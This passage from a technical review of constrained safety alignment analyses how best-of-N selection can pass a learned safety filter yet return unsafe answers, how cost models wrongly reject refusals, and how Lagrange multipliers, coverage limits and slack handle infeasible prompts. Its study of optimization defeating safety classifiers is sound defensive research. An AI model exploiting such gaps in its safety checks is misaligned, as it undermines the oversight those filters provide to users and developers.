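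$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } C(x,y)\le 0,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Among accepted responses, the policy's preferences depend only on reward. On a dangerous request, a more detailed answer usually earns more reward and does more harm, so the accepted responses with the highest reward tend to have cost-model scores just below the limit.

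As with false rejections, the cost model's errors matter most near the safety threshold of 0. If true costs are normally distributed around the score with a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores −0.1 has a 46% chance of being unsafe.

Ranking by reward can make a harmful response more likely even when the cost model gives it the same score as a safe one. In the earlier example, the careful partial answer had a true cost of −2 and a reward of 3. The harmful answer had a reward of 6, and an error of −5 gave it the same cost score. Suppose the reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and the partial answer 99% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^3$, or about 20, and its probability rises to 17%. With $\beta=0.5$ and the same cost-model error, it rises to 80%.

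This depends on the reward model scoring the harmful answer higher than the partial answer. If the scores were reversed, the false acceptance would become rarer under the same formula.

### Safety hacking in best-of-N sampling

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this problem in a simple setting without training. A procedure samples $N$ responses to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest learned reward. If none remain, it returns nothing. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the returned response passes the learned check but is actually unsafe.

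The procedure can select an unsafe response for two reasons, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the presence of unsafe responses in the accepted set, and it depends only on the safety model and on what the language model tends to write. Amplification is the extra probability that reward ranking gives to those responses. If the procedure picked at random from the accepted set, contamination would be the only cause, and drawing more samples would not make a response picked from that set more likely to be unsafe.

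#### Bounds for a given number of samples

For one sampled response, let $p_A(t)$ be the probability that it is accepted, truly safe and has a learned reward above $t$. Let $p_B(t)$ be the same probability for an accepted response that is truly unsafe. For any reward levels $t$ and $s$, the probability of safety hacking, $H_N$, satisfies

$$\big(1-p_A(t)\big)^N-\big(1-p_A(t)-p_B(t)\big)^N\;\le\;H_N,$$

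$$H_N\;\le\;1-\big(1-p_B(s)\big)^N+\big(1-p_A(s)-p_B(s)\big)^N .$$

The lower bound on the probability of hacking is the probability that no safe accepted response exceeds $t$ and at least one unsafe accepted response does, in which case the procedure must return an unsafe response. The upper bound is one minus the probability that some safe accepted response exceeds $s$ and no unsafe one does, since the procedure must then return a safe response.

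The clearest case is when some unsafe accepted responses have a higher reward than every safe one. If $t$ is the highest safe reward, then $p_A(t)=0$. With $p_B(t)=0.01$, the lower bound becomes $1-0.99^N$, which is about 10% for 10 samples, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. With enough samples, a response that turns up once in a hundred becomes the usual answer, because it is selected if it appears even once.

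#### When failure becomes certain

Real safe responses rarely have such a clear ceiling. Suppose that 0.1% of samples are safe, accepted and above the level $t$, while 1% are unsafe, accepted and above it. The lower bound is then 57% at $N=100$ and 60% at $N=500$, but only 37% at $N=1000$. By then a few safe responses have also exceeded the level, so the bound is less informative about which response is selected. Showing that failure becomes certain requires a level that rises with the number of samples.

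Wachi and colleagues therefore consider a sequence of levels $t_N$. If

$$N\,p_A(t_N)\to 0\quad\text{and}\quad N\,p_B(t_N)\to\infty,$$

the probability of safety hacking tends to 1 as $N$ grows. The expected number of safe responses above the level vanishes while the number of unsafe ones grows without limit. In statistical terms, the unsafe accepted responses have the heavier upper tail of learned reward.

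The condition can be met when the reward model's errors vary more on unsafe responses than on safe ones. If the errors have normal-like tails, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$ on safe accepted responses and a larger $\sigma_B$ on unsafe ones, failure eventually becomes certain as long as true rewards lie within a fixed range. An unsafe response will eventually score highest even if unsafe responses are rarer and truly less useful. The uniform-noise model leaves out this kind of uneven error.

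The result also extends from one prompt to many. If the tail condition holds on 5% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least 5%, however safe the other 95% are.

#### Small average errors do not prevent it

A very accurate safety model can still fail in this way. Wachi and colleagues construct a prompt with two possible responses. The safe one has probability $1-\varepsilon$, and both learned models score it correctly. The unsafe one has probability $\varepsilon$. It passes the safety check exactly at the threshold, and the reward model overrates it by a small amount $\xi$, which is enough to put it first. The root-mean-square errors of the safety and reward models are both proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so they shrink towards zero with $\varepsilon$. The probability of safety hacking is

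$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N ,$$

which is at least $1-\delta$ once $N\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of an unsafe answer.

The example is built to fail, so it cannot show how often real systems behave like this. Greater accuracy still helps when the number of samples is fixed. With 100 samples, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the failure rate from 63% to about 10%. But the example does rule out a guarantee based on average accuracy alone. Even if a safety model agrees with human labels 99.9% of the time, that figure cannot show how a system will behave when it searches through many responses.

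### Safety hacking in experiments

In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, each sampled response has a 39% chance of being safe and accepted and a 1% chance of being unsafe and accepted. The filter correctly rejects the rest. Accepted responses have a true reward of 0.8 if safe and 0.2 if unsafe, but the noise in the learned reward is five times as large for the unsafe group. With one sample, 2.3% of returned responses were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from about 0.79 to 0.20. When the noise was equal for both groups, safety hacking disappeared by 32 samples, so sampling more was not dangerous in itself.

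Their experiment with language models is less dramatic. They took prompts from three collections of harmful requests, 714 for testing and 179 for calibration, and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept the responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated at least 95% likely to be safe, and ranked them with Beaver, the reward model released by Dai and colleagues. They then used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety test, as the ground truth for which of the selected responses were unsafe.

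Wachi and colleagues also split the failures at each $N$ into those where the accepted set contained no safe response and those where it contained at least one but an unsafe response had a higher reward. They repeated the analysis with another reward model, Skywork, and with another filter, ShieldGemma.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | Of which no safe response was available | Of which an unsafe response outranked a safe one |
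|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The percentages exclude prompts for which the filter rejected every response, and the parts don't always add up because of rounding. With one sample there is nothing to rank, so every failure comes from contamination. With 256 samples a safe alternative almost always exists, and most failures happen because the reward model scores an unsafe response higher. Under Llama Guard and Beaver, the learned reward rose with $N$, while GPT-5-mini's ratings of the responses for safe helpfulness fell.

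The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because the sampled responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were identical. Changing only the ranking turned a rise of about four percentage points into a fall of about two. The difference probably comes from the models' training data. Beaver was trained on judgements of helpfulness alone, which wouldn't teach it to give a lower score to a harmful answer that is detailed and follows the instruction. Skywork was trained on general preferences, which probably include some dislike of harmful answers. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, separating helpfulness from harm in constrained fine-tuning makes the system more vulnerable to the cost model's false acceptances.

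The ShieldGemma result is weaker because the increase is less than three percentage points and each rate has a standard error of about one point. More samples also reduced the share of cases in which the filter rejected everything, from 14.2% to 1.3%. If those cases count as safe, the overall share of unsafe answers rose somewhat more, from roughly 10% to between 14% and 15%.

None of the language-model results comes close to certain failure. An increase from 9% to 13% over 256 samples fits the theory, but the theory describes the limit as $N$ grows, and the experiment cannot show whether these prompts meet the tail condition. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. In the *Jev-as-a-Reward* audit, people confirmed only a small part of the harm that an automated judge had found in accepted responses. If something similar is true here, the true rates are lower, and part of the rise could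 come from reward ranking favouring responses that the classifier wrongly flags.

### Staying close to the accepted reference distribution

If harm comes from concentrating on a few high-reward responses, a limit on concentration should reduce it. Wachi and colleagues start from the accepted reference distribution, $\pi^\sharp$, which is what remains of the reference model's responses after the filter removes the rejected ones. They measure how far a policy departs from it on a given prompt with a coverage coefficient:

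$$Q_\pi(x)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi^\sharp(y|x)} .$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy concentrates on fewer responses. For example, a policy that chooses evenly from a quarter of the accepted responses has a coefficient of 4.

Let $\kappa$ be the contamination, the probability that a response from $\pi^\sharp$ is unsafe. For any policy that gives only accepted responses,

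$$\big|\Pr(\text{unsafe})-\kappa\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{(Q_\pi-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)} .$$

With 1% contamination and a coefficient of 4, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{3\times0.01\times0.99}$, or about 17%. The probability of an unsafe response is therefore at most about 18%, however many samples the procedure draws. A policy can reach this bound by giving each unsafe accepted response about 18 times its original probability and slightly reducing the probability of every other response. Sampling uniformly from a quarter of the responses has the same coefficient but can't raise the unsafe share above 4%.

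The bound is useful only when contamination is low. It is 5.6% at 0.1% contamination, but 59% at 9.1% contamination, the rate in the Llama Guard experiment with one sample.

Constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes, puts the idea into practice. The procedure limits learned rewards to a fixed range, so that one extreme score cannot dominate, and then gives each accepted response the weight

$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\tilde r(x,y)-\ell}{\eta}\right\} .$$

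$\tilde r$ is the limited reward, a larger $\eta$ spreads the weights more evenly, and $\ell$ is chosen so that the weights average 1. The procedure then draws one response with probability proportional to its weight. If three accepted responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, Best-of-N always returns the third. With $\eta=1$, cPes returns the third 83% of the time and the second 17% of the time. With $\eta=4$, it returns the first, second and third with probabilities 22%, 31% and 47%. The coverage coefficient exceeds 1 by at most the width of the reward range divided by $\eta$.

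In the simulation, best-of-N failed almost every time at 8,192 samples, while cPes with $\eta=1$ kept the rate of unsafe responses between 1.5% and 2.4% at every number of samples. The upper bound for those settings was about 34%. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.02 raised the rate at 8,192 samples to 15%, because the method then behaves more like best-of-N.

The KL penalty used in training also limits concentration, but less strictly. Moving all the probability onto a group of responses that started at 1% requires a KL divergence of only $\log 100$, or about 4.6, but a coverage coefficient of 100. The training penalty is also an average over prompts, so it has the same weakness as average cost limits. A policy could make this move on one prompt in ten with an average divergence of about 0.5. A coverage limit on each prompt would prevent this. However, the evidence does not yet establish that the result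 extends to training. The theorems about best-of-N assume independent samples from a fixed model, while training repeatedly shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this kind of feedback could amplify errors more strongly, but they have not measured it.

Coverage control does not reduce contamination. When the coefficient is exactly 1, the policy reproduces the accepted reference distribution, so a response is unsafe with probability $\kappa$. The method uses only the reward and whether a response passed, and neither identifies the false acceptances. Limiting concentration can be less safe than not limiting it when the reward model ranks well. With Skywork at 256 samples, 8.7% of the responses that cPes returned were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Reducing $\kappa$ requires a more accurate safety model or a stricter threshold, but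 a stricter threshold leaves more prompts with no accepted response.

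## When no response to a prompt passes

When the cost model rejects every response a policy gives to a prompt, there are three possible explanations. The prompt may be truly infeasible, meaning every available response is harmful. It may be falsely infeasible, meaning a harmless response exists but the cost model scores all responses above the threshold. Or it may be unreached, meaning a harmless response would pass but the policy almost never produces it.

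| | Is any response harmless? | Does any response score as safe? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly infeasible** | No | No | A different limit, or no answer |
| **Falsely infeasible** | Yes | No | A more accurate cost model |
| **Unreached** | Yes | Yes, but the policy rarely gives it | More training or more samples |

The sampled responses all have positive scores in each case, so a trainer who looks only at the scores can't tell the cases apart. A truly infeasible prompt can also look feasible if the cost model wrongly accepts a harmful response to it.

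### When every response is harmful

The idea of true infeasibility comes from the control of vehicles and robots. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, study reinforcement learning with a separate safety limit for each state, where a state is the situation in which the system starts. They call a state $s$ infeasible if its expected total cost, $v_C^\pi(s)$, exceeds the limit $d$ under every policy $\pi$:

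$$v_C^\pi(s)>d\quad\text{for all }\pi .$$

Their simplest example is a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no policy avoids the collision. The driver's choice still matters, because full braking reduces the speed at impact to 10 m/s.

Ma and colleagues distinguish these states from those that are unsafe only under the current policy. A car 50 metres from the obstacle can stop in time, but it will crash if the policy brakes too late. The car's state corresponds to an unreached prompt, where a better policy would solve the problem.

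Unlike the driver, who cannot opt out of the situation, a language model can usually refuse. Whether refusal makes every prompt feasible depends on what counts as harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* labels a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intention. Under that rule, a plain refusal is always safe, so no prompt is infeasible. Peng and colleagues use a cost model based on a similar assumption, that every prompt has some response with a cost of exactly zero. This assumption lets them treat safe/unsafe labels as comparisons with an imaginary borderline response, but it does not guarantee that such a response exists or that the policy could produce it.

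If the true cost includes the harm of withholding help, even a refusal can exceed the limit. Suppose a parent writes that a child has swallowed some tablets and asks what dose is dangerous. A bare refusal could delay treatment, while a full answer would give a figure that someone else could misuse. The model can still refer the parent to emergency services, which is probably safe by any reasonable standard. The prompt is infeasible only if every possible response, including the referral and any partial answer, exceeds the limit. This could happen if the parent has no way to reach help and the model lacks the information to give safe advice.

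Prompts with no passing response are probably rare at a threshold of zero. A stricter threshold makes them more common. For example, a referral with a true cost of −2 passes at zero but fails at −3. Measuring how common these prompts are would require labels that count omissions as harm. A cost model trained without such labels would score a bare refusal as safe, and a strict threshold could then push the policy towards bare refusals.

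### When the cost model rejects refusals

A cost model can reject even a refusal, so a prompt can be falsely infeasible without involving an unusual emergency. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives an example in which a user wants to obtain sensitive information from government databases. The response refuses, calls social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) dangerous and unethical, and tells the user not to attempt it. The Safe RLHF cost model scores this response 0.70, which counts as unsafe. The violation is small whether 0.70 is a raw score, for which the threshold is zero, or a probability of harm, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.85, but a strict limit still rejects the response.

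The same work measures how common this is on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Human reviewers counted 179 correct refusals from a Safe RLHF model and 191 from the new model, CS-RLHF. The counts based on the Safe RLHF cost model's verdicts were only 14 and 51. If a refusal counts as correct when the judge scores it as safe, which is the natural reading, the cost model rejected at least 92% of the refusals that reviewers judged correct from the Safe RLHF model and at least 73% of those from CS-RLHF.

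A test on 1,000 other prompts found a similar pattern for responses in general. A human expert confirmed that at least 714 of the Safe RLHF model's responses were safe. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 86 of these, so it rejected at least 88% of the safe responses. It also accepted 8 harmful ones. The cost model developed for CS-RLHF accepted 714 safe responses and 72 harmful ones. About 91% of the responses each cost model accepted were safe, so the stricter Safe RLHF cost model accepted far fewer responses without making the accepted set much safer.

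Peng and colleagues found a much higher acceptance rate. In their evaluation, a Safe RLHF cost model accepted 90.58% of the responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF, whereas here it accepted 94 out of 1,000. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Peng and colleagues used the test set that accompanies the cost model's training data, while the 1,000 prompts come from a collection built around jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a model's safety training), role-play and indirect requests. The two evaluations may also have used different versions of the cost model or different cut-offs. The developers of a competing cost model ran the 1,000-prompt test on their own data, which is another reason not to treat 88% as a typical rate of false rejection.

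The counts are also of single responses, while a prompt is falsely infeasible only if every response fails. If the cost model wrongly rejects one refusal, it may or may not reject all the others, depending on the cause of the error. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes two causes.

The cost model may be overly sensitive to particular words. The rejected refusal contains "dangerous" and "unethical", and a shorter refusal without them might pass. If such words are in the prompt instead, rewording the response may not help, because the error is then a prompt offset that raises the score of every response to that prompt.

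The other cause is the way the cost model learns from comparisons. When two harmless responses are compared, training raises the score of the slightly less safe one. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safe/unsafe labels. In a constructed example with five responses, the comparisons push a safe response's score above zero. This can explain why a cost model rejects some harmless responses, but not why it rejects all of them, because the safest response is the safer one in every comparison and so comparisons only lower its score. Only the labels, not the comparisons, can correct a prompt offset.

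### A separate multiplier for each state

What training does with an infeasible prompt depends first on whether the prompt has its own multiplier. In the method of Ma and colleagues, each state has one, $\lambda(s)$. The policy maximises reward minus $\lambda(s)$ times the excess cost at each state, and the multipliers respond to that excess. If each multiplier were a separate number, the update would be

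$$\lambda_{t+1}(s)=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_t(s)+\alpha\,\big(v_C^{\pi_t}(s)-d\big)\big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. When the state is safe, the bracket is negative and the multiplier falls. When the state is unsafe, the multiplier rises until the policy changes its behaviour there.

Ma and colleagues give a proof that the multiplier of an infeasible state grows without limit. The cost of such a state exceeds $d$ under every policy by definition, so the bracket is always positive and every update raises the multiplier. Their proof uses only the sign of the update. It is incomplete without the assumption that the excess stays above some fixed amount $\varepsilon$, because a sum of ever smaller increases can level off. Under that assumption and with a constant step size, the multiplier is at least $\alpha\varepsilon t$ after $t$ updates. For the car that cannot stop in time, $\varepsilon$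 is the excess cost under the best possible braking.

For a feasible state, standard optimisation theory says that the best multiplier is zero if the limit has no effect on the policy, and positive only if the cost is exactly at the limit. Together, these results give a way to read the multipliers:

| Multiplier $\lambda(s)$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Zero | The state is feasible and the limit is not restricting the policy |
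| Positive but finite | The state is feasible and its cost is at the limit |
| Growing without limit | The state is infeasible |

A multiplier can't become infinite in a finite training run, so Ma and colleagues chose a cut-off. At the best policy, the pull of the reward balances that of the constraint, and the multiplier should be about the ratio of their average strengths. This ratio was 2 in their navigation tasks, so they treated any multiplier above 2 as a sign of infeasibility.

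They illustrate this with a simulated robot that has to reach a button without hitting obstacles. When moving blocks surrounded the robot, its multiplier rose above 2, and the robot turned aside and waited. The multiplier fell to a finite value once a block moved away, and to zero as the robot approached its goal. This is one chosen episode, so it doesn't show how often the cut-off is right.

The evidence for separate multipliers as a training method is stronger. In 100 test episodes of the button task, the method broke the limit on dangerous actions 3 times, compared with 52 to 73 times for three methods that used an average limit. It also earned less reward, 17.1 compared with 18.8 to 25.7.

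With separate multipliers, one infeasible prompt need not affect the others. Hounie and colleagues stored one multiplier for each training example when training language models. A robot can be in infinitely many states, so Ma and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the multiplier from the state. Changing the network's weights to raise the multiplier for one state also changes it for others.

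Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes training unstable. A multiplier always reacts late to the policy, so it overshoots by continuing to rise after the policy has become safe. In a network, the overshoot spreads to nearby states and penalises safe behaviour there. As the policy changes, it also visits different states, and training on these can erase valid penalties for hazards that the policy no longer meets.

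Their remedy has two parts. One is an extra penalty on the square of the violation, which acts immediately, without waiting for the multiplier to catch up. The other replaces the usual update of the network's weights. The method calculates a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\big\},$$

and trains the network to match it. Here $F(s)$ is the long-run violation from state $s$ and $\rho$ is the weight on the squared penalty.

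Zhang and colleagues found larger swings in training when they kept the usual update. They also mapped the multipliers across a simulated arena. At high speeds, the network trained the older way gave high values almost everywhere, while theirs still distinguished the obstacles and their surroundings from safe ground. These results fit their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they did not introduce an error at one state and measure how far it spread.

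The remedy does not stop an infeasible state's multiplier from growing. $F(s)$ is positive there under every policy, so the target rises with every update. The proof that the multipliers converge does not cover this case because it assumes a finite optimal multiplier exists.

Both studies used simulated control tasks, and a multiplier network for prompts might behave differently. If it behaved the same way, a falsely infeasible prompt could raise the penalty on prompts with similar wording or subject matter. For example, a cost model that rejected every answer to a novelist's question about picking locks could raise the penalty on ordinary questions about how locks work, even if it scored the answers to those questions correctly.

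### One multiplier for all prompts

RePO, the method of Peng and colleagues, has a single multiplier $\lambda$ that never falls, so infeasible prompts affect training on all the others. Suppose 1% of prompts have an unavoidable cost of 5 and the policy answers all other prompts with a cost of zero or less. The mean rectified cost is then $0.01\times5=0.05$. With a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.005 per step and goes from 1 to the cap of 15 in 2,800 steps, which no change to the policy can prevent.

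A higher $\lambda$ directly affects only responses that score above zero, including false rejections, because RePO trains on responses that score as safe using reward alone. Suppose a harmless answer to some other prompt has a score of +0.5 and a reward 3 points higher than that of a refusal that passes. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the objective based on the rectified cost favours the answer by $3-0.5\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the answer is ahead by 2.5 points. After 1,000 steps $\lambda$ reaches 6 and the two are level. At the cap the refusal is ahead by 4.5 points, so the infeasible prompts have made the policy refuse an unrelated request.

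Safe RLHF also has a single multiplier, but it limits the average cost, so low-cost prompts can offset the infeasible ones. If the other 99% of prompts have an average cost of −6, the overall average is −5.89 and the multiplier falls.

On the infeasible prompts themselves, a high multiplier pushes the policy towards the response with the lowest score. Ma and colleagues describe the result as the safest possible policy for an infeasible state, which is true if the cost model ranks the responses correctly. In the earlier example, an offset of +7 turned the true costs of a refusal, a careful partial answer and a harmful answer into scores of 1, 5 and 10. Suppose their rewards are 0, 3 and 6. With correct scores, the refusal and the partial answer both have a rectified cost of zero, so a policy under a high multiplier gives the partial answer because its reward is higher. With the offset, the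 partial answer's rectified cost is 4 points higher than the refusal's, so the policy refuses for any $\lambda$ above 0.75.

A pure prompt offset therefore makes the policy less helpful but not more dangerous, provided the multiplier is high enough. Response-level errors have less predictable effects. In this example, if the cost model underestimates the harmful answer's cost by more than 9 points, that answer gets the lowest cost score and the multiplier pushes the policy toward it.

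### Slater's condition

The usual theory of multipliers rules out this kind of endless growth, but only under an assumption called Slater's condition. The condition requires some policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. For a limit on average cost, this means a policy with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]<0,$$

strictly below the limit. If the problem is also convex, strong duality holds, which means that a trainer can replace the constraint with a penalty at the right multiplier and get the same best value. Convexity is a reasonable assumption if the unknowns are the probabilities of the responses, but it does not generally hold for the weights of a neural network.

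The spare room also limits the size of the best multiplier, $\lambda^*$. Let $J^*$ be the value of the objective (reward minus the KL penalty) for the best permitted policy. Suppose another policy has an average cost of $-m$ and an objective value of $J_0$. At the best multiplier, no policy can have a penalised objective above $J^*$. The penalised objective of the safer policy is $J_0+\lambda^*m$, so

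$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J_0}{m}.$$

If a policy that always refuses has an average cost of −6 and gives up 3 points of the objective, the best multiplier is at most 0.5. As $m$ approaches zero, the bound grows to infinity and no longer limits the multiplier.

A limit on the mean rectified cost always has $m=0$, because rectified costs are never negative and no policy can satisfy the limit with slack. Refusing every request doesn't create any, because a response with a cost of −6 has the same rectified cost as one at the threshold. Peng and colleagues say one of their main reasons for developing RePO was that Slater's condition is likely to fail under strict constraints. They describe its $\lambda$ as a penalty that never decreases, rather than a traditional multiplier.

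Slater's condition guarantees that a finite multiplier works, but one can still work when the condition fails, and often does if there is no KL penalty. For example, if a harmful answer has 3 more points of reward than a safe one and a rectified cost of 3, any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the safe answer better, and the best policy never gives the harmful one.

With the KL penalty, the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero as the multiplier grows, but no finite multiplier makes it zero. If the reference model gives each of the same two answers half the time and $\beta=1$, the best policy for a given $\lambda$ gives the harmful answer with odds of $e^{3-3\lambda}$. Its probability is then 50% at $\lambda=1$, 4.7% at $\lambda=2$ and 0.25% at $\lambda=3$.

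The design of language models has the same effect. The last step of a model is usually a softmax, a formula that turns scores for the possible next words into probabilities that are all greater than zero. The model therefore gives some probability to every response within its length limit, including harmful ones. If any of these responses has a cost above the threshold, the mean rectified cost is positive, and strictly speaking no softmax policy satisfies the constraint. Sampling rules that discard the least likely words can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, but training adjusts the full distribution.

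A multiplier can therefore keep growing even when a prompt is feasible, so the speed of growth is more informative than growth alone. Suppose the prompt with the two answers has its own multiplier, which starts at zero with a step size of 0.1, and the policy adjusts fully after each step. The multiplier grows roughly logarithmically, reaching about 3.3 after 1,000 steps and only 5.6 after a million, because the violation shrinks almost as fast as the penalty grows. If instead every response had a cost of at least 3, the multiplier would grow at least linearly, reaching at least 300 after 1,000 steps and 300,000 after a million.

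### When sampling finds nothing

In best-of-N sampling there is no multiplier to grow. In the procedure that Wachi and colleagues analyse, the system abstains if the filter rejects all $N$ responses. If each sampled response passes with probability $q$, and the samples are independent, the probability of abstaining is

$$(1-q)^N .$$

| Probability of passing, $q$ | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
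|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When $q$ is small, it takes about $3/q$ samples to reduce the probability of abstaining to 5%, or roughly 300 samples at $q=1\%$. An unreached prompt can therefore require many samples, but drawing more eventually produces a passing response. Drawing more does not help with a falsely infeasible prompt, because $q$ is zero.

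The average pass rate across prompts predicts abstention poorly because $q$ can differ greatly between prompts. If half the prompts always pass and half never do, the average is 50% and the system abstains half the time at any $N$. A long run of rejections also doesn't prove that $q$ is zero for a prompt. A prompt with a pass rate of 1.2% has about a 5% chance of producing no accepted response in 256 samples.

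Drawing more samples can also be harmful. On a truly infeasible prompt, the right outcome is to abstain, since any response that passes is a false acceptance, and each extra sample adds another chance of one. A drop in the abstention rate on these prompts is therefore not an improvement, because it comes entirely from the cost model's errors.

During training, an unreached prompt causes a different problem, because the policy learns only from the responses it samples. A passing response with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 draws. Until one appears, the multiplier grows as it would for an infeasible prompt. Graded costs can help, since training can favour the less harmful of several rejected responses and move the policy towards a passing one in stages. A pass/fail score can't do this when every sampled response fails, because they all receive the same score.

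### Separating true infeasibility from model error

A large multiplier cannot show why a prompt is failing, because it is updated using only the learned cost. Suppose the least harmful response to one prompt has a true cost of +1 and the cost model scores it correctly. On another prompt, a refusal has a true cost of −6, but the cost model's offset of +7 raises its score to +1. If the policy always gives these responses and the step size is 0.1, both multipliers rise by 0.1 per step, even though the first prompt has no safe response and the second can be safely refused.

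This was less of a problem in Ma and colleagues' simulated tasks, because the simulator labeled each dangerous action directly. Their method still had to estimate future costs, but not learn what counted as harm. They can therefore use the multipliers to distinguish states that a better policy could make safe from states that no policy can. With a learned cost model, a growing multiplier shows at most that no policy can satisfy that model.

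A better check uses responses that don't come from the policy. For each prompt with a large multiplier or no accepted samples, a trainer could write a short refusal, a referral to appropriate help and a careful partial answer, and score all three. If one passes and people agree that it is harmless, the prompt is feasible and the policy has not learned to answer it well. The trainer can also compute the probability that the policy gives to that exact text, which is a lower bound on $q$.

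If all three responses fail, people need to judge them without seeing the scores. One harmless response is enough to show that the cost model is wrong. If people find all three harmful, the prompt may be truly infeasible, although someone could still think of a better response. People can also check a random sample of the failing prompts. If they find a harmless response for each of 100 sampled prompts, the share of truly infeasible prompts in the failing group is probably below 3%.

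Scoring one fixed refusal after many different prompts would take even less work. Where refusing does no harm, "I can't help with that" should have about the same true cost after every prompt, so large differences in its score are mostly errors. If it scores −5 after most prompts and +1 after one about locks, the lock prompt probably has an offset of about 6 points. People would still have to exclude prompts where a refusal could do harm, such as the question about the tablets, because a higher score may be correct there.

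## Slack variables, capped penalties and fallback answers

If no response to a prompt passes, a trainer can relax the limit for that prompt or supply an answer that does not have to pass. The usual way to relax a limit is to add a slack variable, $u$, an amount by which the cost may exceed the limit $d$:

$$C(x,y)\le d+u,\qquad u\ge 0 .$$

The objective then penalizes $u$. Every prompt becomes feasible, because any response is allowed with enough slack, and the size of the penalty determines which response is optimal.

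### Linear prices and capped multipliers

Suppose each unit of slack costs $M$ points of reward. Buying more slack than a response needs would waste reward, so the best $u$ equals the excess cost, and training maximises

$$R(x,y)-M\,\{C(x,y)-d\}^+ .$$

With $d=0$, this is reward minus $M$ times the rectified cost, so penalizing slack linearly is the same as penalizing rectified cost with a fixed coefficient $M$.

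The price also caps the multiplier. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the relaxed constraint, the training objective is

$$R-Mu-\lambda\,(C-d-u)=R-\lambda\,(C-d)-(M-\lambda)\,u .$$

If $\lambda$ were above $M$, the last term would grow with $u$, so adding slack would raise the objective without limit. The multiplier must therefore stay between 0 and $M$. On an infeasible prompt, no policy can remove the violation, so the multiplier rises until it reaches $M$ instead of growing forever.

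Conversely, capping a multiplier sets a penalty on slack. RePO caps its multiplier at 15 and, for Alpaca-7B, weights each reward point by 0.1. Taken at face value, these settings penalize each unit of excess cost by 150 reward points, so the policy would rarely use slack except where it cannot meet the constraint.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* gives two conditions under which capping the multiplier has no effect. Some policy must meet every limit with some margin, and the permitted range must include an optimal multiplier. An infeasible prompt with its own limit fails the first condition, so the cap always acts as a fixed penalty per unit of violation on that prompt. The result covers limits on expected cost, and the paper's experiment on a 70-million-parameter language model tests only whether training converges.

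LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, shows how much a small amount of slack can save. It chooses a single $\lambda$ so that the responses picked by best-of-20 sampling meet a limit on average cost. For Llama-3.2-3B, tightening the limit had these effects:

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated $\lambda$ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
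| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | – |

If a trainer set the limit at −4.50 but capped $\lambda$ at 1.662, the average cost would be −4.376, which is 0.124 over the limit. That cap is about a tenth of the $\lambda$ needed to meet the limit. When a limit is barely feasible, most of the penalty goes towards removing the last small part of the violation.

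### Quadratic prices

A quadratic price, $\frac{\gamma}{2}u^2$, makes each additional unit of slack more expensive than the one before. The objective becomes

$$R-\frac{\gamma}{2}u^2-\lambda\,(C-d-u),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best slack:

$$u=\frac{\lambda}{\gamma}.$$

This also stops the multiplier $\lambda$ from growing without limit. If the smallest possible excess on a prompt is $v$, each update adds $\alpha\,(v-\lambda/\gamma)$ to $\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The additions shrink as $\lambda$ rises, and $\lambda$ settles at $\gamma v$, which is 3 when $v=2$ and $\gamma=1.5$.

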